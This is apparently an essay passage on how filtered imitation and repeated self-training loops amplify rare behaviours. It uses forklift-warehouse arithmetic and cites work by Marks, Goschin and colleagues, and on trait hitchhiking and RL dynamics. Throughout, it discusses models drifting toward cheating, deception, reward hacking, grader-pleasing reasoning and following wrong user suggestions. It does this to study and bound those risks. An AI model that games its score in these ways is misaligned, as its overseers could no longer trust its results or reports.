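Suppose a forklift job has 20 steps, and the warehouse scores each step separately and trains only on the better half of the actions at each one. Each step's filter can at most double how common an action is, but together they can make a particular sequence of 20 actions 2²⁰ (1,048,576) times as common. If the warehouse instead kept the better half of whole jobs, a sequence could become at most twice as common.

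The difference between filtering whole jobs and filtering by step depends on how many unusual choices a behavior requires. Skipping the check at the blind corner takes only one. If drivers are equally likely to skip it whatever they did before, keeping the better half at most doubles how often they skip it under either filter. Now suppose a driver blocks a fire exit only after five separate bad choices, and drivers make each of them one time in ten. The exit is then blocked in 1 job in 100,000. Keeping the better half of whole jobs raises this to at most 1 in 50,000, while filtering by step can raise it to about 1 in 3,000. Bengio and colleagues argue that serious harm usually takes many coordinated errors, so filtering by step can increase the risk of the gravest harms the most.

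The effects of filters at different stages also multiply. A warehouse might train on the faster half of its recordings, then have the robot propose two plans for each job and carry out the faster one. Each filter can make a given plan up to twice as likely, so together they can make it up to four times as likely.

Repeating a light filter strengthens it the most. Ten rounds of letting the robot drive and retraining it on the faster half of its runs have a limit of 2¹⁰, or 1,024, as in the earlier table of test cases. If the copying is perfect and the score depends only on the job, ten such rounds are the same as one filter that keeps the top 1 in 1,024. In the worst case, the share of runs in which the robot skips checking the corner rises from 5% to 10%, 20%, 40% and 80% over the first four rounds, and from the fifth round on it never checks.

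Each extra round also adds less speed than the one before. If speed follows a bell curve, the first round makes the average job about 0.8 standard deviations faster, and all ten together make it about 3.4 faster, roughly four times the gain. Taylor's limit on hidden loss rises from 2k after one round to 1,024k after ten, a 512-fold increase.

### An optimizer made of filters

Engineers use this loop as an optimizer called the cross-entropy method. It draws a batch of candidate solutions from a distribution, scores them, keeps the top few percent, refits the distribution to those and draws again. Goschin, Weinstein and Littman (2013), in *The Cross-Entropy Method Optimizes for Quantiles*, call it a powerful tool for search in control problems. So repeated light filtering counts as optimization, even if a single round doesn't.

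Goschin and colleagues also showed that when scores are noisy, the method optimizes a quantile, such as the median, rather than the average. Suppose the long route through the warehouse always takes 4 minutes. A shortcut takes 3 minutes one time in five and 10 minutes otherwise, because other forklifts often block it. Drivers use each route half the time and average 6.3 minutes. The fastest tenth of their jobs all used the shortcut, so a robot trained on those jobs always takes it and averages 8.6 minutes. Keeping the faster half instead cuts the shortcut's share to 20% after one round of filtering and training and 8% after two, because the long route has the better median.

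In this respect, a loop of light filters leads to less gambling than a loop of strict ones. But neither loop's result depends on how bad the failures are. Suppose a rarely used route takes 3.5 minutes 99 times out of 100 and ends in a collision once. Keeping the faster half nearly doubles that route's share every round until the robot uses nothing else. The filter discards the collisions each round, but the next robot still collides on about 1% of its trips along that route.

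Goschin and colleagues offer a variant that optimizes the average score, which would account for how bad collisions are if the score did. But any rule that optimizes the average must depend on the size of the scores, so it loses the protection that ranking gives against errors like the one in Chan's bad sentence.

### Training on the model's own successes

In *Safety considerations for online generative modeling* (2022), Marks proposed a loop of this kind to let a model outperform the best people. The model first trains on human recordings, then acts, adds its own runs to the data and keeps training. In the percentile version, which Marks preferred, the target rises along with the scores.

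Marks hoped this would preserve some of the safety of imitation. If nobody in the recordings knocks over a vase, a model that imitates them is unlikely to do so, whatever the score rewards. But Marks warned that after long enough in the loop, the model could come to treat breaking vases, cheating and deception as both normal and high-scoring.

Marks expected such habits to spread slowly. A new trick looks abnormal to the model at first and might take many rounds to become common, which would give people time to notice it and give negative feedback. A simple calculation partly supports this. Suppose a trick starts in one run in a million, always gets a top score and doubles in frequency every round. After ten rounds, a batch of 1,000 runs would contain about one example. After ten more, every run would use the trick. People would therefore have perhaps ten rounds to act if somebody recognized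 the trick, but its share would rise from 13% to 100% in the last three.

Marks also pointed out that bad behavior might not be very different from good behavior, in which case it could appear suddenly. Marks suggested testing this by training such models in small simulated worlds. In one, a gardener can score well by putting a bucket on its head instead of watering the tomatoes. The test was whether this trick would take over quickly or in irregular bursts.

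### Keeping people in the data

Marks's simplest remedy is to always take a fixed share of the training data, such as 50%, from the original human recordings. Marks doesn't work out what this guarantees, so the following calculation is not from the post. It assumes that the model copies its data perfectly in every round.

Let h be the human share of the data, which the warehouse leaves unfiltered, and let q be the fraction of the model's runs that the filter keeps to make up the rest. Let m be the largest factor by which any behavior can exceed its share among the drivers. It starts at 1. The human part of the data contributes h, and the model's part contributes its current factor multiplied by at most 1/q, so

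next m = h + (1 − h) × m/q.

When h and q are both one half, this equals m + 0.5, so the limit rises by 0.5 each round. After ten rounds it reaches 6, compared with 1,024 without the human data.

| Training data in every round | Limit after 1 round | Limit after 10 rounds | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top half of the model's runs only | 2 | 1,024 | Keeps doubling |
| Half human, half from the model's top quarter | 2.5 | 1,536 | Keeps doubling |
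| Half human, half from the model's top half | 1.5 | 6 | Rises by 0.5 a round |
| Half human, half from the model's top three quarters | 1.17 | 1.49 | Never above 1.5 |
| Nine tenths human, one tenth from the model's top half | 1.1 | 1.125 | Never above 1.125 |

The limit stays bounded whenever the fraction the filter keeps is larger than the model's share of the data. So the human share alone doesn't make the loop safe. If half the data comes from people and the filter keeps a quarter, the limit can still double every round.

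The remedy also protects good habits. Every behavior keeps at least half of its original share of the data, however many rounds the loop runs, so the drivers who clear obstacles always make up at least 5% of it.

The cap also limits how often the robot can use rare good methods. If one driver in 1,000 has an excellent way of stacking pallets, a cap of 1.5 means the robot will use it in at most 0.15% of jobs. Marks wanted the loop so that models could improve on people, but the settings that limit the risk also limit that improvement.

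The weak assumption is that the model copies perfectly. Suppose each round of training adds a dangerous error to an extra 1 in 10,000 of the model's runs, and that the error always saves time and no driver ever commits it. If each round trains only on the top half of the model's runs, the error appears in about 20% of runs after ten rounds. If half the training data is human, it appears in about 0.11%, and if the filter then keeps the top three quarters of the model's runs instead of the top half, it never exceeds 0.03%. Human data help even more here than they do with perfect copying, but only in situations that the human recordings contain. If the robot starts working night shifts that no driver ever recorded, all the examples of night driving are its own, and keeping the top half still doubles the error rate there each round.

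### Choosing the kept fraction

People usually pick q by hand. Jeremy Gillen has proposed setting it according to the score's accuracy instead, with a stricter filter for a more accurate score. The damage from the score's errors should then stay roughly constant as the score improves. Gillen accepted that some damage remains, because behaviors whose scores are too high still pass a little too often.

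A crude version of this idea needs only an audit. Suppose a manager checks some jobs by hand and finds that the stopwatch is badly misleading in 2% of them. If the filter keeps a fraction q of all jobs, then in the worst case all the misleading jobs pass and make up 2%/q of those kept. If 4% is tolerable, the manager can keep as few as half the jobs. With a better timing system that misleads in only 0.5% of jobs, the manager could keep as few as an eighth.

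Ten rounds of filtering that each keep half the samples can multiply errors by up to 1,024. To satisfy the same rule, the stopwatch would have to mislead in no more than about 4 jobs in 100,000. Checking a few hundred jobs by hand can't establish a rate that low.

The warehouse could instead set a limit on the total effect of filtering and divide it across rounds. If it wants no behavior to become more than twice as common over ten rounds, it can keep the fastest 93.3% in each round. If it filters at each of 20 steps, the same limit lets it keep the best 96.6% at each step. Developers who report only the fraction kept in a single pass leave out the total effect, which is what matters.

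### Why habits spread that nobody chose

These limits describe the worst case. How much a particular habit actually grows depends on how strongly it goes together with the score. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, derived the answer and found that it was the Price equation, which biologists use to describe natural selection. Give each output a weight equal to its new probability divided by its old one. If each output keeps its own traits, then

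change in the average of a trait = covariance of weight and trait.

A filter gives a weight of 1/q to everything it keeps and 0 to everything it drops. For the faster half of the warehouse's jobs, in the worst case, the equation gives the same changes as counting the jobs did. Skipped checks rise by 5 points and cleared obstacles fall by 10. Soubki and colleagues compare this to a Soviet experiment in which breeders selected silver foxes only for tameness and, within a few generations, also got floppy ears and spotted coats.

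Their main experiment shows how much small selections can change a model when the score contains no error. They trained a small Qwen model on multiple-choice arithmetic and rewarded it only for correct answers. Each question came with a user's suggested answer, which was right 10% to 90% of the time, depending on the training run. After 100 updates, the models whose suggestions had been right at least half the time followed almost every wrong suggestion in a test, while those whose suggestions had been right 10% or 25% of the time did not. With four options, a suggestion that is right 25% of the time is no better than a guess, which probably explains the difference. The equation accounted for the measured change to within 0.033.

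The equation describes changes but can't forecast a whole reinforcement learning run, because nobody knows the later weights in advance. A filter's effect is easier to forecast, because its rule fixes the weights before training starts. But the equation assumes that no new outputs appear, and imperfect imitation produces them.

The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) attempts to forecast how reinforcement learning changes behavior. It found that the rates of various behaviors after the imitation stage were informative, but that they could change dramatically afterward. Combining a behavior's starting rate with its advantage under the reward improved predictions. In the report's simplified equation, a behavior's log-odds grow in proportion to π(1 − π), where π is its share, so they grow about 250 times slower at a share of one in 1,000 than at one half. In a filtering loop, by contrast, a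 rare trick that always passes doubles every round, however rare it is. On these simplified assumptions, a loop of light filters could spread a rare trick sooner than reinforcement learning that acts equally strongly on common tricks.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., December 2026) introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favors strategies that work across many tasks, such as seeking reward.

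An earlier toy model, *Physics of RL*, explains the intuition. A habit such as taking the north aisle helps with one task, while thinking about how to please the grader might help a little with all of them. If practice on one task strengthens the general habit in the others, adding tasks can make up for the general habit's very low starting rate. The model depends on strong assumptions, including that getting better at a task directly doesn't make the grader-pleasing approach any better at it. A commenter objected that if thinking about the grader merely prompts a model to use skills it already has, there is no reason for training to favor it.

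The selection part of this work applies directly to a loop of filtering and imitation, because the Price equation holds for any reweighting. The experiments don't apply directly, because van der Weij and colleagues tested their framework on reinforcement learning. The prediction about variety requires habits to transfer between tasks, which would never happen in a perfect imitator of each task's data but probably would in a real neural network. A habit could then grow by more than a factor of 1/q in one task because it had passed the filter in others.

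Filtering recordings once can do little to select for attempts to satisfy the stopwatch if the drivers didn't know about it, because none of them was trying to. A language model that writes out its reasoning and trains on its own successes may already reason about its grader now and then, and in every round that reasoning can pass the filter and be trained on again.
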